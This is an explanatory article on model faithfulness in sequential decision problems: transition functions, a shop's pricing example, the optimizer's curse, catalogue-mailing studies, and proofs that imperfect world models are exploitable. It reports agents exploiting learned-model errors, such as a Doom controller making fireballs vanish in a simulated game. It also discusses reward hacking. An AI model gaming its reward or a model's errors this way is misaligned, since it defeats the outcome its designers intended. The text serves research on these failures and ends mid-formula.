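# Model faithfulness in sequential decision making: when the best policy for the model is wrong for the world

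## Transition functions and how they miss real dynamics

In a sequential decision problem, a decision maker acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Examples include a retailer setting a price every week, an airline selling seats before a departure, and a robot stacking dishes. To plan ahead, the decision maker needs a rule for how its actions change the situation. This rule, called the transition function, is almost always an approximation in practice, so the best plan under the rule can still turn out badly in the world. Model faithfulness is, roughly, the property of a rule that prevents this.

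In *Sequential Decision Analytics*, the operations researcher Powell counts at least fifteen fields that study sequential decisions, with eight systems of notation among them. The fields include optimal control and reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards), and the underlying parts are the same in all of them.

### The parts of a decision problem

A shop that sells one product and sets its price every Monday faces a sequential decision problem. Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, describes every such problem using five elements: state variables, decision variables, exogenous information, a transition function and an objective function.

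The state is the information the model carries from one step to the next. For the shop it might be last week's price, last week's sales and the stock on the shelf. Powell's test for a proper state is that it holds everything necessary and sufficient to compute rewards, constraints and the next state. The decision, which most of the literature on learning calls the action, is this week's price. Exogenous information is whatever arrives after the shop has committed itself, such as how many customers walk in. The transition function takes the current state, the action and the new information and gives the next state:

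next state = f(state, action, new information)

Reinforcement learning represents the effect of the new information as a probability, p(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. If the shop includes the week's sales in the next state, its demand equation is part of the transition function, and most of the problems will come from that equation. Below, "the model" means the transition function the planner uses, not the process that actually drives customers' behavior.

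The objective function adds up rewards. The shop's reward in a week is its revenue. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state: "always charge $10" is one, and "cut the price whenever stock passes 200 units" is another. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest value, where value is the total reward the policy is expected to bring in. Since a dollar next year usually counts for less than a dollar today, planners shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

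value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that count. A weekly γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 weeks, and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. At 0.99, a steady $1,000 a week is worth $100,000.

A policy's model value is the total reward it is expected to earn inside the model, and its real value is the total it is expected to earn in the world. A planner can compute only the model value. Dynamic programming, the classical method, works backwards from the final step to find the best action for every state, but it requires perfect knowledge of the dynamics (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). It guarantees only that the policy has the highest possible model value. In an article for the operations research society INFORMS, *A Universal Framework for Sequential Decision Problems*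 (2023), Powell warns of a related mistake, in which people optimize a simplified model of the future and take the answer for an optimal policy.

A model is faithful if it ranks the policies under consideration in the order of their real values, up to a stated tolerance. A faithful model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that overstates every policy's revenue by a fifth ranks the policies correctly. Faithfulness also depends on which policies are compared, so a model may be good enough for choosing between prices of $10 and $9.50 but useless for larger price changes. The tolerance is included because misordering two policies doesn't matter to a shop when their real values differ by only a few dollars.

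A process is Markovian if, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. Powell defends two claims that seem to conflict: "All properly modeled problems are Markovian" and "All models of real applications are (possibly) non-Markovian." Both can be true, because a modeller can add variables to the state until the problem on paper is Markovian and still not know everything in the past that affects what the real system does next.

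### Hand-written and learned models

People get transition functions in two main ways. They write them down from what they know, or they fit them to data.

Hand-written models range from a few equations to, in Powell's experience, thousands of lines of code. A model of a battery that trades with the power grid needs only one equation for its charge and one for the price. Demand models are nearer the small end. *Discreteness to Convexity* (2024), a paper on planning price promotions, uses a linear equation in which this week's demand is a seasonal level, minus a multiple of this week's price, plus nonnegative multiples of several past prices, plus terms for the prices of other products. A low price last week therefore lowers demand this week, which the paper calls the post-promotion dip effect. The running example in *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (Gundem and Qi, 2025) is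 an equation that uses last week's demand instead of last week's price. In the paper's grocery setting, strong sales today usually signal strong demand tomorrow. Both equations are reasonable, but they can predict different demand after a busy sale week.

Gammelli and colleagues' generic recipe for a learned model is to run a starting policy, record each state, action and next state, fit a function that minimizes the squared error of its next-state predictions, and then plan with that function. Retail practice follows the same order. The review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019) describes work in which researchers learn a demand model from data and then place it inside the objective of a price optimizer. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports a current system of this type. It uses LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision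 trees, and pools all the company's promotion groups in one dataset so that predictions for products with little history can draw on data from the rest. In robotics, the learned model is often a world model, a neural network that predicts video or a compressed form of it.

The distinction between hand-written and learned models is not sharp, because people usually fit the coefficients of a hand-written equation to data and always choose the inputs to a learned model. In one study covered by *Data Analytics in Operations Management*, the researchers gave their demand model the current price, the previous price and the lowest price within a fixed number of past periods. Those inputs limit what information about the past the model can use. A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters can make it match the real dynamics. A large neural network with the wrong inputs is misspecified in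 this sense, just as a straight line fitted to a curve is.

### A shop whose customers remember last week

Suppose the shop charges either $10, its full price, or $7 in a sale, and ignore costs. True weekly demand depends on this week's price and on last week's:

| | After a full-price week | After a sale week |
|---|---|---|
| Full price ($10) | 100 units, $1,000 | 60 units, $600 |
| Sale ($7) | 160 units, $1,120 | 110 units, $770 |

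Demand can behave like this because customers buy extra when the price is low and store it. *Pricing Policies for Selling Indivisible Storable Goods to Strategic Consumers* (2015) cites Martin Pesendorfer's study of ketchup in Springfield, Missouri, supermarkets, in which he found that demand at low prices depends on past prices, as it would if households had bottles left over from the previous sale. Remembering past prices can have a similar effect, even if customers store nothing. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024), customers buy more when today's price is below a reference price and less when it is above. If past discounts have lowered the reference price, $10 seems expensive and $7 no longer seems like a bargain.

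The shop's records cover 100 weeks in ten identical cycles, each with one sale week followed by nine weeks at full price. The sale week always comes after a full-price week. The shop sells 160 units in the sale week, 60 the week after, and 100 in each of the remaining eight weeks. A cycle brings in $1,120 + $600 + 8 × $1,000 = $9,720, or $972 a week.

An analyst fits a model with no memory, whose only input is this week's price. Its best prediction for a sale week is the average of the sale weeks, 160 units. For a full-price week, it is the average of the full-price weeks, (60 + 8 × 100)/9, or 95.6 units. The usual measure of fit is one-step error, the distance between the model's prediction and the truth when the model starts from a real state. This error is zero in the ten sale weeks, 35.6 units in the ten weeks that follow them, and 4.4 units in the other eighty. The average is about 7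 units, which is a good fit for a shop that sells an average of 102 units a week.

Multiplying by price gives a predicted revenue of $1,120 for any sale week and $956 for any full-price week, so the optimal policy under this model is a permanent sale. The shop adopts it and takes in the $1,120 that the analyst promised in the first week, but only $770 a week from the second week on.

| Policy | Weekly revenue in the model | Weekly revenue in the world |
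|---|---|---|
| Permanent sale | $1,120 | $770 |
| One sale week in ten | $972 | $972 |
| Permanent full price | $956 | $1,000 |

The model ranks the three policies in the reverse order of their real values. Discounted totals are also reversed. If γ is 0.99 and the shop has just had a full-price week, a permanent sale has a model value of $112,000 and a real value of $77,350, while permanent full price has a model value of about $95,600 and a real value of $100,000. This is usually called model exploitation, where a policy gets a high model value because of the model's errors, so its real value is lower.

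In the middle row of the table, the model's total is right to the dollar because two errors cancel. The model predicts too little for most full-price weeks and far too much for the week after a sale. A manager who checked the total against the takings of the last two years would find a perfect match, because the errors cancel on the old calendar of one sale in ten, but they don't cancel on any other calendar.

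The old calendar never had two sale weeks in a row. The records contain eighty weeks of full price after full price, ten of sale after full price, ten of full price after sale, and none of sale after sale. Under the permanent sale, every week after the first is a sale week following another sale week, so the records contain no examples of it.

The shop therefore has two separate problems. The analyst left last week's price out of the state, which makes the model misspecified, and the records contain nothing about repeated sales. Adding last week's price fixes the misspecification. The new model includes the 40-unit drop in the week after a sale, so it correctly shows that occasional sales are a poor policy, since each one gains $120 in its own week and loses $400 in the next. But the fourth number, for repeated sales, is still a guess. An additive equation like the one in *Discreteness to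 Convexity* would fit the three known cells and fill in the last with 160 + 60 − 100 = 120 units. The truth is 110, so this model still overstates the profit from a permanent sale, at $840 a week, but it ranks all three policies correctly. A more flexible model could put almost anything in that cell. Any guess above 143 units would make the permanent sale look best again, as the old model's guess of 160 did.

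The shop example exaggerates the dip after a sale, which cancels two thirds of the 60 extra units that the sale brought in. *The estimation of pre- and postpromotion dips with store-level scanner data* (Van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink, 1999) puts the dip for tuna and toilet tissue at between 4 and 25 percent of the current sales effect. A later paper by the same researchers, *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data*, used another method and found a larger figure. About a third of the extra sales came from other weeks, a third from other brands and a third from new demand for the category. A single sale in the shop breaks even when the dip is 12 units, or 20 percent of the bump, which is within the 1999 range. At the shop's prices, then, memory could plausibly determine whether an occasional sale is profitable, and a modeller could not settle the question by calling the effect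 small.

The dip after a promotion can also be hard to see. Studies of sales by store often fail to find one, and *The post-promotion dip puzzle* reports that the effects in household purchases are present but much smaller than earlier work had suggested. Still, leaving out the dynamics produces measurable errors. *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (Hendel and Nevo, 2006) uses two years of scanner data to estimate a model of households that can stockpile. It finds that static estimates, which are equivalent to the analyst's memoryless model, overstate how strongly customers respond to a product's own price by 30 percent. Like the shop's error, this makes every price cut look better than it is.

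### Other sources of error

Leaving out last week's events is only one way a model can misrepresent real dynamics. *Modeling uncertainty*, a guide drawn from Powell's textbook, lists twelve categories of uncertainty in sequential problems, including errors in estimates of how a market responds to price, theft from inventory, and staff who override an instruction. A few sources of error matter especially for models that are fitted to records and then used for planning.

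Shops record sales, and sales cannot exceed stock. If a shop has 130 units in a sale week and 160 customers want one, it records 130 sales. Gundem and Qi describe the same problem with rotisserie chicken: a discount on a warm weekend empties the shelf before evening, and the retailer never learns how many people came too late. Treating sales as demand therefore understates what the product could earn in the weeks when demand is highest. In the example shop, a model fitted to sales of 130 units in each sale week would predict $910 for a sale against $956 for full price. The shop would correctly stay at $10, but only because this second error happened to cancel the first, which it cannot rely on.

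Gundem and Qi show that stockouts cause a further problem when demand depends on past demand. If tomorrow's demand depends on today's and the shelf ran empty today, the shop doesn't know its current state. The last observation is no longer enough to predict the next one, and a correct model has to include the whole run of consecutive stockouts. Standard planning methods assume that the planner can see the state, so they do not apply without modification.

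Records are confounded when something that influenced the past decisions also influenced the results. Suppose the manager held sales only in holiday weeks, when the product would have sold 130 units even at $10. The records still show 160 units in sale weeks and about 100 in the others, so a model fitted to them attributes all 60 extra units to the price cut, which caused only 30 of them. Medical records have the same defect when doctors give the stronger drug to sicker patients.

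Some models predict only the average outcome when the planner needs the full distribution. Suppose demand is 50 units in half of the weeks and 150 in the other half, and the shop stocks 100. A model that uses mean demand predicts sales of 100 units every week, for $1,000. The shop actually sells 50 in the slow weeks and 100 in the busy ones, for an average of $750, because unsold stock in a slow week doesn't make up for sales lost in a busy one. The harm depends on the problem. Gammelli and colleagues give an inventory example in which weekly demand is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the cost grows with the squared gap between stock and demand. Replacing that distribution with its mean of 1.1 lowers the predicted cost of the final week, starting from an empty shelf, from 1.3 to 1.01, but the best order is one unit either way.

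A transition function can also miss how people respond to the policy itself. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical relationships in economic data reflect the decision rules people followed under past policies. When the policy changes, people change their rules, and the estimated relationships change too. Lucas was criticizing the practice of fitting a large model of the economy to historical data and then using it to compare policies that had never been tried. The textbook example is the Phillips curve, a historical association between low unemployment and high inflation. The association depended on how much inflation people expected, and those expectations would change if a government tried to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, as economists thought it could.

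The shop can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it announces a sale every tenth week, regular customers learn the date and put off buying in the weeks before. Van Heerde and colleagues estimate dips in sales both before and after promotions, as one would expect if customers wait. Sales in an ordinary full-price week would then depend on the calendar instead of staying fixed at 100 units. Adding more past prices to the state would not fully fix the model, because these customers respond to the price they expect next week. A faithful model would need to represent how customers form that expectation and how a new policy would change it.

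The real dynamics can also drift without any such reaction. If a competitor opens across the street, for example, a transition function that was right when the analyst fitted it becomes out of date.

Finally, the data may be sparse or wrong. The PepsiCo team found missing weeks in its historical records, inconsistent promotion labels, and price entries that differed from store prices because the systems had updated late. Cleaning can fix some of these problems, but it can't add events that never happened. Gundem and Qi's analysis has a separate term for the loss from what they call blind spots, cases in which the best policy would lead to a longer run of stockouts than any in the records. No estimator can recover that loss from the records alone. The example shop's empty cell is a similar blind spot, and more weeks on the old calendar would not fill it, because a calendar with one sale every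 ten weeks never has sales two weeks in a row.

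## Why optimization finds a model's errors

An imperfect model overrates some policies and underrates others. A planner picks the policy with the highest model value, so an overrated policy has a better chance of being picked than an underrated one, even in a single choice among a few options. If planners picked policies at random, the two kinds of error would roughly balance over many decisions.

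### One choice among several options

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three projects that are worth the same. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so each estimate is right on average. The firm takes the project with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average. If σ is $100,000, the firm should expect to fall $85,000 short of its forecast, whichever project it takes.

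The overstatement grows with the number of options. The highest of n scores lies below some value v only if all n scores do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single score lies below v. From this, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the expected winning score, with f as the density of a single score:

expected winning score = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

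Smith and Winkler's own figures stop at ten options. The formula gives the last two rows below.

| Equally good options | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The sizes depend on the normal distribution, but the winner's average overstatement can't be negative as long as the scores are unbiased. The winner is the project with the highest score, and the best project is the one with the highest true value. The winner's true value is therefore no higher than the best project's, and its score is no lower. This means the winner's overstatement is at least as large as the error in the best project's score. That error averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

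When all the options are equally good, the curse makes the forecast too high, but the firm loses nothing by its choice. When the options differ, the overstatement is smaller, but the firm can choose a worse option. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. An error in the simulation made the published overstatements too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With a spacing of 1σ, the winner's score is too high by 0.54σ, rather than the 0.22σ first published, and the firm picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With a spacing of 3σ, the overstatement falls to 0.07σ and the firm picks the best option 98 percent of the time. The old numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

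Errors shared by all policies do less harm than errors that differ between them. If an oil company compares several ways of developing one field, a wrong estimate of the oil in the ground raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves their order much the same. A model can therefore overstate every policy's revenue by a fifth and still be faithful.

Errors do more harm when they are unequal in size. Suppose ten options are equally good, but the standard deviation of the score is $10 for nine of them and $100 for the tenth. The tenth option gets the highest score about 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if the errors were equal, and when it does, its score is about $90 too high on average. Choosing the highest score therefore favors the options measured least accurately.

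Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. If true values vary between options about as much as the scores err, the adjusted score lies halfway between the raw score and the average option's value. When every score is equally noisy, the adjustment corrects the forecast without changing the choice. When some scores are noisier, it moves those further toward the average, which can change the choice. Ben-Haim accepts that the adjustment removes the optimizer's curse but questions where the analyst would get the probability distributions it requires.

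### Why a policy search is worse placed

A planner compares far more options than a firm with three projects. With two possible actions in each of 52 weeks, there are 2⁵² schedules, or about 4.5 quadrillion. But the overstatement grows slowly with the number of options. For the best of n normally distributed scores, its expected value is at most σ√(2 ln n), or about 8.5σ here. Many schedules also share most of their weeks, so their errors are correlated, which limits the overstatement further.

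A more serious problem is that the planner makes a new choice at every step and adds up the estimates for the actions it chose. Suppose that two actions are equally good every week, and that the planner's estimate of each action's weekly profit has an independent error with a standard deviation of $50. On average, the action with the higher estimate is overrated by $28, so a planner that takes it every week overestimates the year's profit by about $1,470. If the schedule were fixed in advance, the weekly errors would partly cancel, and the error in the yearly total would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $361.

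Actions also determine which states come next. A planner can therefore favor an action because the model overestimates its reward or the chance that it leads to a valuable state. In dynamic programming, the value of today's state includes the value of the best action tomorrow, so an overestimate at one state raises the values of all the states that lead to it and makes the planner more likely to head for them.

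The errors are also unequal, because the data came from a policy that preferred some actions to others. States that the old policy rarely reached and actions that it rarely took have few records, so their estimates are noisy and, like the tenth option above, optimization selects them too often. The shop in the previous section had no records to support its estimate for repeated sales.

### The mail-order catalogue studies

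The first good evidence of this effect in business data comes from a company that sells women's clothing by mail. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, wanted to improve how the company chose which customers to send each catalogue. Firms usually mail a catalogue to the customers who seem most likely to order from it. This ignores later effects, such as when a catalogue brings no order now but makes one more likely next season.

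The researchers had purchase records for about 1.73 million customers and records of 133 mailings over six years. They described each customer on each mailing date with 13 variables, including the time since the last purchase and the number of recent catalogues, and grouped similar descriptions into 1,000 states. Half of those states were for active customers, who had bought something in the past three years. For each active state and each action (mail or don't mail), they averaged the profit and counted how often customers moved to every other state. These averages and counts made up the model. Dynamic programming then found the mailing policy with the highest model value.

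They did this twice, once with 1.64 million customers and once with a random sample of 100,000 of them. The table gives the model value of an average active customer. A lower interest rate gives later profits more weight.

| Monthly interest rate | Old policy, large sample | Optimized policy, large sample | Optimized policy, small sample | Small sample's excess over large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87% | $141.29 | $260.03 | $275.45 | 5.9% |
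| 3% | $55.82 | $74.14 | $78.31 | 5.6% |
| 5% | $35.45 | $42.40 | $44.90 | 5.9% |
| 10% | $17.80 | $19.57 | $20.90 | 6.8% |
| 15% | $11.29 | $12.36 | $13.20 | 6.8% |

The forecast from the small sample is 6 to 7 percent higher at every interest rate. Both samples describe the same customers, so having less data can't have improved the company's prospects. The small sample's estimates are noisier, which gives the optimizer larger errors to exploit, even with an average of 4,703 observations for each pair of state and action. The policy also changed. At the 15 percent rate, the policy computed from the small sample mails to 27 percent of customers, compared with 21 percent for the large sample.

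The five rows are weaker evidence than they appear because they all reuse one small sample, which could have been a lucky draw. The large sample's values are also model values and may be too high. Some of the increase from $141.29 to $260.03 could be error, and the table can't show how much.

The old policy also left the data uneven. On each date, the company mailed to 93 percent of some of its most valuable customers and 9 percent of some less valuable ones. If individual profits vary equally under both actions, the estimate for mailing to these less valuable customers is about three times as noisy as the estimate for not mailing to them. Simester and colleagues recommend using their method only in states where the company has tried both actions often enough.

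Part of the small sample's higher value may have nothing to do with choosing. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, show that the value of a fixed policy can be biased even when every estimate in the model is unbiased. They write the values of all states under a policy as

value = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where R holds the expected rewards, P the transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. Errors in R average out because R enters linearly. Errors in P don't, because of the inverse. For example, suppose a customer brings in $1 per period and stays for the next one with probability 0.95. If γ is 0.99, the customer is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or $16.81. An analyst who is equally likely to estimate 0.92 or 0.98 is right on average about the probability, but the resulting values are $11.21 and $33.56, which average $22.38.

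To see how much such estimates vary in practice, Mannor and colleagues used the same company's data with a model reduced to 64 states. They split the 1.72 million customers into 250 equal groups and estimated the old policy's value separately from each. The full data gave an average value of $28.54 across the states. Each group supplied about 10,000 observations per state, yet their plot of the 250 estimates has a scale from $24 to $31. Simester and colleagues valued the old policy only on the large sample, so their table can't separate this bias from the effect of optimization.

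Fresh data can expose both effects. If the optimizer chose an action because of a lucky run in one sample, the luck is unlikely to recur among new customers, and re-estimating the policy's value on their records gives a lower figure. Simester and colleagues point out that this check fails when the error comes from the form of the model. The shop's memoryless model had this kind of error. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to a curved response, and most of the records lie at one end. The line fits well there and badly at the other end. A new sample with records in the same places produces nearly the same line, so the error goes undetected. If the optimized policy moves customers toward the badly fitted end, the company acts on that error.

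### An agent trained inside a learned game

A neural network can have errors that no one would think to look for. The best-known early demonstration is an experiment in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task built on the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

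Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They trained one network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. The second network outputs a probability distribution, and the simulated game draws each new frame from it. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. They then trained a small controller to pick the moves, using only the simulated game, and ran it in the real one.

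In some of the learned games, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs fade away as they began to form. Neither trick works in Doom. Unlike a normal player, who sees only the screen, the controller could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find. The table gives average scores over 100 runs, with standard deviations.

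| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survives almost to the limit in the learned game but scores slightly below random play's 210 in the real one. Raising the temperature makes the learned game more random, which makes it harder and the model's errors less reliable to exploit, so the controller has to learn to dodge. The real score peaks at a temperature of 1.15 and then falls, presumably because a game that is too random is hard to learn from.

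These results mix two kinds of failure. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters hardly ever fire, whatever the player does, so a controller could score 2,000 without exploiting any error. The vanishing fireballs are closer to exploitation in the strict sense, because the controller earns its score through particular moves that trigger the model's errors. The experiment also offers no way to choose the temperature from the learned game alone. The score in the learned game is highest at the temperature where the score in the real game is lowest, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

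*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the same failure in a simpler setting, a maze where a learned model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. The paper's models of ten-by-ten mazes, trained on 500 recorded moves, predicted about 88 percent of transitions correctly. If a model adds a wall that isn't there, the planner loses a few steps to a detour, but if it leaves out a real wall, a planner looking for the shortest path will go through the gap whenever that saves steps. A few missing walls can therefore ruin the plan even if the model gets nearly everything else right. Robot policies trained inside video models can fail in the same way.

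For the same reason, a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that an agent may end up in the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong. They add that a very inaccurate model can still produce a good policy if its errors lie in states that the policy never visits. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect exploitation mostly where the model is uncertain because it had little data, which fits the catalogue results. But uncertainty doesn't always reveal errors, because a model of the wrong form can be confidently wrong, as in the straight-line example.

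### A proof that reversals are nearly unavoidable

The examples so far leave open whether a better model could be imperfect and still safe to optimize. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, answers that for most large sets of policies it could not, if "safe" means that the model never ranks two policies the wrong way round. The paper calls a model and the world exploitable, for a given set of policies and a given reward function, if the set contains policies A and B such that

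model value of A > model value of B, and real value of B > real value of A

The permanent sale and permanent full price were such a pair in the shop. A model that passes this test never reverses the true order of two policies, although it may give them equal value when one is better. It is therefore close to a faithful model with a tolerance of zero.

By Theorem 1, a set of policies always contains a reversed pair if two conditions hold. First, the model and the world must each value some policies differently from others, and they must not rank all policies in the same order. Second, the set must contain an open subset, which means that some policy stays in the set after any small enough change to its action probabilities. For example, a policy that holds a sale with probability 0.3 after a full-price week and 0.1 after a sale week can change slightly in any direction.

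The argument treats value as a function of the policy's action probabilities, with one function for the model and another for the world. The gradient of each function is the direction in which value rises fastest. Suppose that near the current policy, adding one percentage point to the first probability is worth $3 in both the model and the world, while adding a point to the second is worth $2 in the model and $1 in the world. Either increase alone raises value in both. But lowering the first probability by one point and raising the second by two changes the model value by −$3 + $4, a gain of $1, and the real value by −$3 + $2, a loss of $1, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

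Wherever the two gradients point in different directions, some step improves the policy in the model and worsens it in the world. If the gradients are exactly opposed, every step that improves the policy in the model has this effect. To rule out such steps, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open subset, though their lengths may differ. The paper proves that the model and the world then rank all policies identically, including those outside the subset. This follows because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and a relation between such functions that holds throughout a small region extends to the whole space.

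Reversals also occur among policies that a planner would consider. By Corollary 2, the theorem still holds if the set contains only policies whose model value is within ε of the best, however small ε is. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state with a probability of at least, say, 0.99. Restricting the search to policies that are nearly optimal in the model therefore doesn't remove the reversals, because it limits differences in model value to at most ε but doesn't limit differences in real value.

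The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, so an imperfect model may rank every policy in such a set correctly, as the shop's repaired model did with three pricing calendars. Deterministic policies also form a finite set when the numbers of states and actions are finite, but this may not help much in practice. The catalogue company's 500 active states and two actions allow 2⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and a model estimated from data is unlikely to rank them all correctly.

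### Comparison with reward hacking

Reward hacking is the corresponding failure for a wrong reward function, in which the agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on the one they meant. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined it as occurring when two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts this definition by replacing the reward functions with transition functions. Skalse and colleagues' proof that hacking is unavoidable on large policy sets doesn't carry over directly, because value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, which must also be nonnegative and add up to one. The newer paper's Theorem 1 avoids this problem by working with the values themselves, and it gives the earlier result as a special case.

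The paper also shows that every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the policy's discounted number of visits. The proof starts with a reversed pair, in which the first policy is better under one transition function and the second is better under the other. It keeps only the first transition function and defines a new reward for each state-action pair, equal to the second policy's discounted visits minus the first policy's. The new reward favors the second policy and the original reward favors the first, so the two rewards are hackable. The new reward is a device for the proof, and a developer with a bad demand model would still need to fix it.

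The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward function gives reward only for pressing the left button and another only for pressing the right one. They rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite order, so they are hackable. But neither reward depends on the state, so no error in the transition function could change the value of either policy.

Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases, some other reward function ranks the policies somewhat differently from the original without reversing any pair. The 2026 paper finds that transition functions have no such guarantee and presents this as bad news, but its counterexample is milder than that suggests. In it, one policy earns the full reward in every state, one earns nothing in any state, and a third falls in between. Every possible transition function ranks these policies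 in the same order, so no model can rank them differently, whether harmlessly or harmfully. Which finite sets are safe remains an open question.

### Limits of the theorem

The proofs cover problems with finite numbers of states and actions, such as a shop that counts its stock and chooses prices from a list. They don't cover continuous problems, such as controlling the joint angles of a robot arm, or problems in which the planner can't see the full state. The paper leaves both to later work.

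The theorem also proves only that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the set, not that a planner will choose the worse of the two. A model with many reversals can still rank the right policy first. The reasons to expect planners to run into harmful reversals are the optimizer's curse and experiments like the one with Doom.

Finally, the definition ignores the size of a reversal. A model counts as exploitable whether the two policies it reverses differ in real value by a cent or by enough to bankrupt the shop. The paper therefore adds a version with a tolerance, ε, which counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the world. Under this version, an imperfect model can be safe for every set of policies if the planner doesn't look too many steps ahead.

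## How small errors grow over a long horizon

How far ahead a planner can safely look depends on how much small errors at each step add up. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. It bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the world, given the size of the model's errors and the effective horizon.

### The simulation lemma

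Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that only the model's transition function is wrong. For each state and action, the model's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its next-state probabilities and the true ones. Let δ be the largest such error. If a running machine breaks down in 1 percent of weeks and the model leaves breakdowns out, the probabilities of "running" and "broken" are each off by 0.01, so δ is 0.01.

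Suppose one policy runs in the model and in the world from the same starting state. The two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − δ, so the random draws can be linked so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The runs earn the same rewards until they separate. After that, they may never meet again, and in the worst case one earns 1 at every later step while the other earns nothing.

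With an effective horizon of h, all the rewards after a separation are worth at most h − 1. A chance δ of losing them costs δ(h − 1), and adding up this cost over all steps, with discounting, multiplies it by h:

gap ≤ δh(h − 1)

If δ is 0.01 and h is 100, the original lemma allows a gap of 99. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this sum counts too much. It includes a new separation at every step, although two runs that have already separated can't do so again. The chance that they are still together after t steps is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, so their expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives a smaller bound:

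gap ≤ δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

In the same case, this comes to 99/1.99, or about 50. The table keeps δ at 0.01 and changes the horizon.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At short horizons the gap grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by 20. At long horizons the gap levels off just below the highest possible value, while the original bound rises far above that value.

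Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. Their two-state example has the same structure as the machine if nobody ever repairs it. The machine earns 1 each week it runs, so its model value is 100. The weekly 1 percent chance of a permanent breakdown has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99, which reduces the real value to 50.3.

The lemma compares one policy's value in the model with its value in the world, and it also gives a bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy. That loss is the sum of three parts: the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy's value, the best policy's value in the model minus the chosen policy's, and the amount by which the model overestimates the chosen policy's value. The second part is never positive, because the planner chose the policy with the highest value in the model. The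 first and third are each at most the gap, so the loss is at most twice the gap. For δ = 0.01 and h = 100, this limit is 99.5 out of 100.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to work out when a planner can rule out large reversals. If the model reverses two policies by more than the tolerance ε, its errors on them add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of the errors exceeds ε. If the tight bound is no higher than ε, no such pair exists. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the paper's Theorem 2:

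safe horizon = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

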